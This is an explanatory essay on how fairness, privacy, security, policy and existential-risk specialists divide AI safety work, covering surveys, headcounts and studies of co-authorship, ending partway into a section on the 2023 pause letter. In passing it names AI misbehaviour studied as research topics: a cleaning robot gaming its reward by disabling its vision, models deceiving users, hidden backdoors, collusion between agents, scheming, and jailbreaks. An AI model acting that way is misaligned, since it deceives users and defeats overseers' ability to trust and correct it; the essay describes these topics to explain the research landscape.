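# How AI policy, privacy, fairness and security specialists divide the work of AI safety, and how their work relates to existential risk

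## The groups of specialists and how they are organised

AI safety, in the broadest sense, is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Several groups of specialists do this work, and most had their own training, employers and laws before anyone thought of them as parts of one field. Fairness researchers look for systems that treat some groups of people worse than others. Privacy specialists protect personal data, and security specialists defend computer systems against attackers. Policy specialists write and apply the rules under which companies and states build and use AI. A fifth group works on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They usually also work on catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity could recover.

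These are working labels, and plenty of people fit two of them. Someone who tries to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent is doing security work and catastrophic-risk work at once. Still, the groups differ in fairly stable ways. (In the table, "frontier developers" are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.)

| Group | Typical harm | Training | Employers | Where they meet | Law |
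|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Worse errors or worse treatment for one group of people | Computer science, statistics, law, sociology | Universities, campaign groups, "responsible AI" teams in companies | The FAccT conference (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) | Discrimination law |
| Privacy | Exposure or misuse of personal data | Law, compliance, software engineering | Company privacy offices, regulators, law firms | The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), US state privacy acts |
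| Security | Theft, sabotage or hijacking of systems | Computer science, IT operations | Company security teams, security firms, state agencies | ISACA, an association for security and audit staff; USENIX Security | Computer-crime and cybersecurity law |
| Policy | Missing, weak or badly aimed rules | Law, political science, economics | Governments, think tanks, developers' policy teams | No single place; the IAPP for company staff | The EU AI Act |
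| Existential risk | Extinction, mass death, loss of human control | Computer science, mathematics, philosophy | Non-profits, frontier developers, some universities | Online forums, workshops at machine-learning conferences | Very little until recently; now the AI Act's rules on the most capable models |

### Fairness, privacy and security

These three fields all predate large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

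Fairness research took its present shape in the 2010s, out of disputes about software that already influenced decisions about people. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the program had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. The program's maker answered that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Statisticians soon proved that a score that predicts imperfectly cannot meet both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters, which is one reason the field includes lawyers and sociologists as well as programmers.

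A typical task is an audit, such as the one in 2018 in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of parliamentarians through three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from their face. The worst program misjudged about a third of the darker-skinned women, while none misjudged more than 1% of the lighter-skinned men. Bias is only one concern of the wider AI ethics community. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say its topics include misinformation, breaches of privacy, the use of artists' work as training data without consent, and private concentration of power.

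Privacy work has a mathematical side and a legal side. The best-known idea on the mathematical side is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. A procedure for analysing data is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, someone who sees the result can learn very little about whether a particular person's record was in the data.

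Most people with "privacy" in their job title, however, do legal and administrative work. Their typical task is to write an impact assessment, which reviews what a new system will do with personal data. In ISACA's (2026) survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals, 51% used the GDPR as a framework and 45% used a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. In the same survey, 55% of respondents said that at least half of their privacy staff had started out in a completely different field.

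Security research on machine learning goes back at least to spam filters, which spammers evaded by rewording their messages. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it, and a large literature on such attacks followed. In the usual method, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it, a researcher first writes a "threat model", a description of what the attacker wants, can do and knows, and then measures how well the system holds up. Security specialists often do red-teaming, in which they play a malicious user and try to make the system misbehave. AI security also covers protecting banks, hospitals and everyone else from attackers who use AI.

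### Policy specialists

Policy specialists are the most loosely organised of the groups. One might draft a bill, another lobby against it, and a third work for a company it would regulate. Many of the jobs are in Washington or Brussels because legislators work there.

The phrase "AI governance" covers quite different jobs. It refers to the rules, offices and procedures that companies and states use to direct how AI is built and used. In a bank, that might mean checking that a credit-scoring tool complies with the law. In a think tank, it might mean working out which future models a government should license. Compliance work like the bank's is becoming a profession. The IAPP, which began as an association of privacy officers, now also calls itself a home for AI governance and trains AI governance professionals. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, by Kanthasamy and Jones, covered their pay for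 the first time. People in these jobs often turn statutes into instructions that engineers can follow.

### Existential-risk research

The worry that machines might escape human control is about as old as computing. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of a catastrophe in which machines come to dominate people. The research field is much younger. By the mid-2010s, a few small institutes, including the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, were studying the problem full time, mostly through philosophy and mathematics.

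Many AI researchers did not want to discuss existential risk. Conn (2016) watched the four White House symposia on AI held that summer, and described them in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks. Conn recalled speaker after speaker insisting that the talks should cover only short-term issues. Conn was an advocate, but other writing from the time is consistent with this account. In June 2016, Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most previous discussion of safety risks had been hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research.

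The paper Olah was announcing, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), did a lot to make the subject respectable. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set superintelligence aside and wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They used an imaginary cleaning robot to show how accidents arise. The designer may give the robot the wrong goal. If it earns reward only for moving a box, it will probably knock over a vase in the way (negative side effects). If it earns reward for seeing no mess in the office, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking). Or the goal may be right but impractical to check often: the robot should throw out a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask the staff about every object (scalable oversight). Even a robot with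 a good goal can do damage while it learns, say by trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or after it moves from an office to a factory where the behaviour it learned is no longer suitable (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in 2016, briefly endorses the other specialists' work. It says "We strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" before turning to accidents as "another class of problem". Near the end, it describes much research on AI's social impact as closely related to accidents or overlapping with them, and it does not rank these subjects below its own. But it also notes that people often used "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk. Under that usage, privacy and fairness are allied subjects outside the field, so the disagreement behind the later quarrel over the term was already present in the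 paper.

The field grew for years without the usual academic furniture. *AI Development for the Public Interest*, in *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021)

A survey of neighbouring fields found no independent conference for it, only workshops and panels at large machine-learning meetings such as NeurIPS and ICML.

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, uses "AI safety" to mean the community that grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the long-run future deserves great moral weight). It describes a social network that does much of what journals and departments do in other fields. A student might join a university reading group, find the online forums, take career advice from an organisation in the same network and end up building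 language models at a technology company. Forecasters in the community estimate when powerful AI will arrive, and others use those estimates to decide what is urgent. Researchers circulate papers on the forums, and prize competitions pay newcomers to work on questions the community already thinks important. In 2022, much of the money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until it went bankrupt.

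*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses this ethnography to warn that a close-knit group that relies on trust and reputation can become a monoculture, and that this one has a large influence on policy for its size. It proposes a code under which researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims. The ethnography appeared in a special issue on AI and power, which Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, presents as a critique of the industry's hold on debate. The ethnography is good evidence about how the community recruits and persuades, but it can't settle whether the community is right about the risk.

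Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, these researchers left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. The separation is only partial, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* lists faculty members at universities including Cambridge, Oxford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

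The field has moved far from philosophy. Researchers are now studying, for example, how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe "sandwiching" experiments, in which researchers choose a subject where the model is more capable than its supervisor but less capable than an expert. A layperson might try to get reliable medical answers from a model, and a doctor would then judge how well the layperson had done. Researchers hope that methods which pass this test will still work on subjects where no human expert exists.

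### What "AI safety" covers

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to end the dispute over the name "AI safety" by adopting its broad meaning. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes bias audits and work on differential privacy.

They think most safety researchers would agree with this if asked. But philosophers distinguish the concept people believe they are applying (the manifest concept) from the one that actually guides their use of a word (the operative concept), and Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the operative concept of AI safety is often narrower. They say researchers talk as though the field were about catastrophes from future systems, or a branch of safety engineering, and treat bias and privacy as marginal. For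 example, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines the field by long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most tasks. It then cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the landmark paper, although Amodei and his co-authors deliberately avoided resting their case on such scenarios.

The boundary matters because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. The two groups also seldom write papers together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer two main reasons for drawing the boundary broadly. First, there is no sharp break between the two groups' work. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal computations, could help to detect both models that deceive their users and discrimination that depends on how an algorithm reaches its decisions, not only on what it decides.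 Second, they argue that funders and governments should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, whichever group it comes from.

The first argument is stronger. Judging efforts on their merits requires some way of comparing them, and the groups disagree most about how to do that. People who accept the Safety Conception can give very different answers when asked how many unfair rejections by a hiring program are as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. Some critics go further and argue that attention to existential risk takes attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. A shared name has some value because it brings both sides into the same discussions, but they would still have to argue about priorities.

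Wang is more relaxed about the ambiguity. He treats AI safety as a "boundary object", a term loose enough for different communities to cooperate around it without agreeing on a definition. In his American examples, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) includes discrimination and independent audits under safety, while SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used "safety" to cover civil rights, labour disruption and biosecurity. It is hard to see how a stricter definition would have held that coalition together. The drawback is that people can sign up to "safety" and find out later that they meant different things.

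### Inside ordinary companies

Most organisations that use AI do not train frontier models, and their specialists tend to work together in the compliance department. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) uses a spring 2024 IAPP survey of more than 670 respondents in 45 countries. In the survey, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, including 30% of those that did not yet use AI. The privacy department had the main responsibility for this work in 22% of organisations and legal and compliance in another 22%, followed by IT (17%), data governance (10%), ethics and compliance (6%) and security (5%).

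The IAPP's report also places half of AI governance professionals in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. That figure equals the sum of the shares for the departments in charge (22%, 22% and 6%), so it probably counts organisations rather than individual staff. Privacy's share may also be too high because a privacy association ran the survey. 65% of respondents worked for organisations with headquarters in North America.

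Privacy offices took on responsibility for AI partly because they already had a procedure for assessing risk. The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation describes the processing and its purpose, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to the people concerned and how it will address those risks. Companies extend this to AI by adding questions to the assessment form. They might ask where the training data came from, whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, or whether a member of staff can overrule the system.

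The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* describes how several companies organise this work. IBM made its Chief Privacy Office responsible for AI, expanded the office's existing program for tracking privacy assessments to cover AI systems, and eventually renamed it the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. Mastercard screens its AI projects and concentrates on those that use personal information or may affect people, society or the company's reputation. Its core team calls in other experts as the risks require, such as an intellectual-property lawyer, and sends anything potentially high-risk to a council that the chief privacy officer co-chairs. At the staffing company Randstad, the legal and data protection department was the first to notice the legal implications of machine learning, in 2018, and AI governance is now based in that department. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS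 also uses a security method called a "purple team". Any employee can join the team, which attacks the company's AI tools and works out how to fix them.

A form that starts from personal data should catch a recruitment tool that mishandles applicants, but it has no obvious box for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since that harm need not involve personal data.

The IAPP's report does not mention existential or catastrophic risk. It comes closest when it discusses Cohere, which builds language models for businesses and planned to publish a safety framework in line with several voluntary agreements. One of these was the UK's Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers made promises in 2024 about severe risks from their most capable models. The omission is not very surprising, because most of the companies in the report buy AI or build modest systems with it, and no law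 required them to consider the risk of extinction.

Sentinella and colleagues favour putting the privacy department, or the ethics and compliance department, in charge. Their evidence is that respondents were more confident of complying with the EU AI Act where those departments led (67% and 74%, against 52% overall). This evidence is weak because the survey took place before the Act entered into force, when nobody could have tested that confidence.

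By August 2026 the IAPP had not published a 2026 edition of the report, but it had published broader surveys. In *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) used more than 600 responses from April to June 2025 and argued that companies can no longer treat privacy separately from AI governance, online safety and cybersecurity. For IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), nearly 600 specialists each chose the three most important risks from a list of 22. Politicians' neglect of governance and compliance came first, with 24%, followed by AI accelerating or compounding other risks, with 23%. State-backed cyberattacks drew 21%. None of the top ten risks is specifically about an AI catastrophe, though a respondent who feared one could have chosen the second risk.

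IAPP's *Digital governance in 2026* says the silos between privacy, cybersecurity, AI, ethics and legal compliance have "effectively collapsed". These groups were all inside the company to begin with. They also compete somewhat over new areas of work. On 30 November 2026, the IAPP published an analysis whose title says AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, belong under privacy law rather than AI law.

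### How many people

Each of these groups is counted in a different way. ISACA has more than 190,000 members, but they include auditors and risk managers as well as security and privacy staff, and most presumably spend little time on AI. Fairness researchers are even harder to count, because many hold ordinary posts in computer science, law or sociology and no professional body registers them.

The IAPP's survey indicates demand for AI governance staff inside companies but gives no total. Organisations expected to need an average of 9.8 people on AI governance over the following year, and only 10 of 671 expected to need no additional people. But only 8% were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time. Companies most likely meant to give the work to people they already employed, as IBM and Randstad had done.

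The most careful count is of existential-risk researchers, perhaps because they worry about how few they are. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The author's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The paper uses "AI safety" in roughly the narrow sense, but its categories include research on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), which security researchers might also count as theirs. The non-technical group also overlaps with policy specialists, so adding up the groups would count some people twice.

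The author listed organisations, including 67 active ones on the technical side, and looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation.

The non-technical list grew from 45 organisations with 489 full-time equivalents to 49 with 500 between versions of the post. Part of the rise since 2022 comes from listing more organisations rather than from new recruits.

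Readers of the post found further problems. One noticed that an organisation was listed twice. Others thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low, and the author agreed that people who work on safety only part of the time could be missing. The most useful objection was that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, suggesting that the earlier counts had missed people. The reader who raised it calculated that, if that pattern holds, the true technical figure would be 50 to 100% higher than the current one, or between 900 and 1,200.

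## What research papers show about the split

Research papers are better evidence than headcounts of whether the groups work together, because every paper names its authors and many discuss other people's work. Two recent studies use papers to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics. Both use "safety" in roughly the narrow sense, which here includes making systems reliable, and count fairness work as ethics.

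### Who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four were machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, and five were about language processing. The other three were FAccT, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and SaTML (a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning).

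Most of those papers had nothing to do with either field. To find the ones that did, Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "AI regulation", and kept any paper that matched at least one. This let in far too many papers. In a test on 225 papers of known type, the safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the others, while the ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers and 56% of the others. So Roytburg and Miller used a Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to reject any of the 11,831 matching papers whose main topic was something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions by hand, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

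The keywords also decided which field a paper belonged to. Its score was

$$\frac{\text{safety matches}}{\text{safety matches} + \text{ethics matches}}$$

A paper with a score of 1 counted as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Authors received scores in the same way, based on all their papers together.

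The main result is about homophily, the share of ties in a network that join two people of the same kind. Here a tie means that two researchers have written a paper together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo work on safety, and Dev and Eva work on ethics. The three safety researchers have all written with one another, which makes three ties. Dev has written with Eva, and Cleo has written with Dev. Four of the five ties are within a group, so homophily is 80%. Random pairing would give about 40%, because four of the ten possible pairs are within a group. Homophily is lower for each group taken alone, at 75% for safety researchers (three of four ties) and 50% for ethics researchers (one of two), because the tie between Cleo and Dev counts against both groups but only once in the total.

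Roytburg and Miller measured homophily among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These percentages imply that random pairing would have given about 51%. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels 1,000 times, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a figure as high as the real one.

The meaning of the 83.1% is less clear. Of the 4,564 authors, who had all published on these subjects more than once, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% had mixed scores, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both. Under the paper's definition, a pure safety author can never have written with a pure ethics author, because the keywords in their joint paper would count towards both authors' scores and make at least one of them mixed. Homophily among pure authors would therefore be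 100% by definition. The ties across the divide must involve mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller presumably placed each of these on whichever side they leaned towards. Someone with six safety keywords and five ethics keywords would then count as a safety researcher.

Co-authors also share their paper's keywords, which makes them more likely to get the same label and so exaggerates the split. Shuffling the labels afterwards doesn't correct for this. The safety list may understate the split, because it includes "testing" and "validation", words that a fairness researcher might easily use. Some of the authors labelled as mixed have therefore probably never worked in both fields. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact figure isn't very reliable.

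Roytburg and Miller also examined who connects the two communities. In the small example, the shortest path from Ana to Dev runs through Cleo, who is a bridge. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, and they kept that sentence in the version they published in July 2026. But the detailed results give the figure for authors, not papers, with the best-connected 5% of authors accounting for 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels, the same authors accounted for 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, rather than from the split.

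The same is true of the claim that these links are fragile. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the share of paths that ran through the top 1% from 58.0% to zero, but the share also fell to zero when the labels were random.

In their data, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps along a chain of co-authors, compared with 21.5% when labels were random. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to reach a given safety researcher in five steps than a given ethics researcher. This looks more like a dense cluster of safety researchers with a looser group of ethics researchers around it than two closed camps.

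### Who writes about whom

Researchers who never write together may still read and argue with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for signs of this in the text of 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers were everything that FAccT and AIES had published since 2018. Safety research has no such conference, so the safety papers came from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and the output of 35 laboratories, institutes and other groups, including Anthropic, RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

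They distinguish four ways a researcher can deal with the other field. In *radical confrontation*, the researcher tries to discredit it, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume the systems work better than they do. *Disengagement* means ignoring its concerns. In *compartmentalised coexistence*, one field takes fairness and the other takes alignment, and they avoid discussing how their work fits together. *Critical bridging* means setting out disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together.

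The papers were sorted by two scores from 1 to 4, both assigned by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. "Engagement" measured how directly a paper dealt with the other field's positions, and "integration" measured how far it brought the concerns of both fields into one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. Nineteen papers were excluded because they had no full text.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
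|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement therefore accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as "a deliberate refusal to engage", but 75% of the ethics papers simply never referred to safety research, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics research. A further 21% and 34% did, but too briefly to count. The model's instructions were to give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never addressed the other field as a field, even if the paper used that field's methods. Someone who writes about making a robot's vision robust to noise has no particular reason to bring up hiring discrimination, so leaving it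 out is not a refusal to engage. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had no comparison group, so 95% might be normal even for neighbouring fields that have never quarrelled.

The smaller numbers depend heavily on how the model classified the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed and changed their scores if they found the explanations convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of that improvement came from adopting the model's scores. Only 100 of the papers they checked were a random sample of the disengaged ones, and if the model misclassified even 1% of all disengaged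 papers, the mistakes would outnumber all the confrontational papers.

Still, many more ethics papers than safety papers were confrontational (26 against 6). One explanation is that ethics researchers are angrier, perhaps with good reason, since many believe that safety researchers are taking their funding and attention. Another is that the two groups argue in different places. Criticism of the AI industry is an ordinary subject for a FAccT paper, whereas safety researchers do much of their arguing on forums such as LessWrong, which the study didn't cover. These 32 papers can't show which explanation is right.

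The comparison of topics is probably the most useful part of the study. One of the two authors read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and three kinds of remedy. Racial disparities, facial recognition, software that manages workers, and people's ability to appeal automated decisions came up mostly or only in the ethics papers. Hidden backdoors in models, systems that tamper with their own reward signal, and collusion between AI agents came up mostly or only in the safety papers. Opaque models, bad benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use were concerns in both. The sorting is inconsistent in places. For example, the study lists machine unlearning (making a trained model forget something) as exclusive to safety in one place and as a shared method in another.

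Even when they studied the same topic, ethics and safety researchers often had different goals. Ethics researchers wanted explanations that would help a rejected applicant, while safety researchers wanted to monitor a model's internal workings. On governance, ethics researchers mostly wanted someone to be accountable for harm, and safety researchers wanted systems to stay technically reliable.

The fields came closest to each other on the question of what values an AI system should have. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. In a typical bridging paper, researchers might take a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, and ask whose preferences it uses. Researchers writing confrontational papers were also drawn to the subject, and often denied that a company can combine conflicting values into a single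 target.

*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), found a harsher contrast in 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. But the classifier put each paper in only one category, and its definition of ethics included discrimination and loss of privacy, so a safety researcher's paper on racial bias would probably have been counted as ethics. The contrast therefore comes partly from the definitions, although they can hardly explain why the share of safety papers grew so fast.

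### The specialists who don't fit

A study that labels every paper as one of two types, or "mixed", will always describe the field in terms of two camps. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) reject that division in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They list many other groups with their own views, including AI security professionals, regulators, open-source developers and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They also point out that people disagree on many separate questions, such as whether current methods will lead to machines that can do most jobs, or whether it is dangerous to publish a powerful model for anyone to download. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither camp.

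Bristow and colleagues think the disagreement is real and comes partly from a factual question, namely how likely it is that someone will build AI that humans can't control. Safety researchers tend to think this will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The groups also differ in values. Safety researchers lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worst off. Yet both distrust the technology companies and support many of the same regulations. The subject was touchy enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references and didn't name the people they thanked.

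The two-camp design limits what the study can show about privacy, security and policy specialists. Roytburg and Miller put "data privacy" and "AI governance" on the ethics list, and "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" on the safety list. They told their language model to reject papers about protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats. They sampled none of the main security and privacy conferences, such as USENIX Security, and only 112 of the 6,442 papers came from SaTML. A paper by a privacy researcher and a fairness researcher would probably count as a tie within ethics, so the homophily figure would look much the same whether the two specialisms collaborated often or hardly at all.

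Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also treated privacy as part of ethics. Policy researchers were on both sides, because FAccT publishes legal scholars and the safety collection included RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI. That may be one reason governance came out as a shared topic. About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational ones did, so security researchers seem to have stayed out of both the dispute and the attempts to resolve it.

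Neither study covers people who don't publish. Privacy officers who write impact assessments and red-teamers whose reports stay inside their companies don't appear in co-authorship networks.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants. The main area was technical for 32 of the experts, sociotechnical (such as psychology and empirical fairness research) for 26, governance for 25, and philosophy and ethical theory for 10. Technical researchers worked across disciplines significantly less than the sociotechnical and governance groups did. But 77 of the 93 experts identified with more than one area.

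Bo and colleagues asked all participants to rate four problems: programmers losing their skills, the decline of minority languages, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. The disciplines didn't differ significantly in how serious they thought these risks were, but governance specialists thought them more imminent than technical and sociotechnical researchers did. The disciplines disagreed more clearly about evidence. Technical researchers had a weaker preference than sociotechnical researchers for research with human participants, and some interviewees thought interviews and similar methods were easier to manipulate than numbers.

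Lack of time came first among the barriers to studying people, followed by lack of money. One interviewee said a purely computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had dropped a $300,000 study of people using AI. A PhD student described having to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research for their supervisor. If these accounts are typical, some of the distance between the fields comes from budgets and supervisors, and could remain even if researchers agreed about every risk.

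The survey almost certainly understates the split. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists to bring the two sides together, so people unwilling to engage with the other side were unlikely to attend. The survey also had no separate category for privacy or security.

### Whether to merge the fields

Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics to become one discipline. They propose shared tests in which a model must both resist jailbreaks and treat different groups of people equally. They want conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. They also want each field to borrow the other's tools. Researchers could use interpretability to find bias, and they could use participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help to shape it, to find out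 which values a supervisor should enforce.

The best reason for specialists to cooperate is that one specialist's remedy can undermine another's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic speech biased a language model's predictions against marginalised groups. They also cite a mathematical proof that it is harder to train a model that is both robust and private than one that is only robust or only private. Fairness, privacy and security specialists could each test and approve a separate version of a system without learning that their protections interfere with each other.

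Isolation can also make research worse. Celia Ford's essay in the magazine Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the established conferences and then "rediscover" existing methods. Ford also reports a warning that studies of scheming by AI systems could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research in the 1970s, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into what their animals did. A close-knit group would struggle to notice this sort of error. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of safety research, so the essay isn't an outsider's attack.

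One reason the safety community built its own institutions was speed. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Messaging a friend is also quicker than persuading a reviewer from another discipline. Whether the speed is worth the loss of scrutiny depends a good deal on how soon one expects dangerous systems to arrive, which the two fields disagree about.

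Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging, but they concede another argument for staying separate, which is that independent groups preserve a variety of approaches that a forced synthesis might dilute. If one group has made a bad assumption, the other may not share it. The two researchers also note that people who avoid the quarrel can protect their funding from political fights and get on with concrete work. That seems reasonable for most specialists most of the time, since a cryptographer can help people by improving differential privacy without having a view on superintelligence.

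Merging would also force the two sides to share a budget. Many ethics researchers think existential-risk work diverts resources from present harms, while some engineers complain that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. A joint institution would have to settle such disputes every time it hired someone, and the smaller or poorer side would expect to lose. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees felt that the IASEAI conference still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought the conference's attempts to bridge the two sides had been superficial.

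None of these studies shows that the split has made any AI system more dangerous or less fair. Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between authors, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured what authors wrote about each other. Two fields can both do good work while far apart, and frequent collaboration doesn't guarantee useful papers.

Bristow and colleagues suggest a compromise in which one institution, such as a government department, has separate teams for separate concerns. The teams would keep their expertise, and nobody would have to change their mind about extinction. This would handle many problems well, because most of the work in a bias audit is unrelated to testing for bioweapons knowledge. But the institution would need somebody whose job is to check how the teams' work combines. For example, when one team adds a filter for toxic speech, another has to rerun the fairness tests.

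## Public appeals to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

Fairness researchers and existential-risk researchers rarely attack each other in their papers. They criticized each other much more freely in 2023, when campaigners began circulating appeals for AI companies to slow down and researchers had to decide whether to sign.

### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, two weeks earlier. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, imposed by governments if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called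 for permanent measures, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm from AI, and public money for technical safety research.

Kahn (2023), in Fortune, counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* also named Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The total eventually reached 31,810, but no major developer paused.

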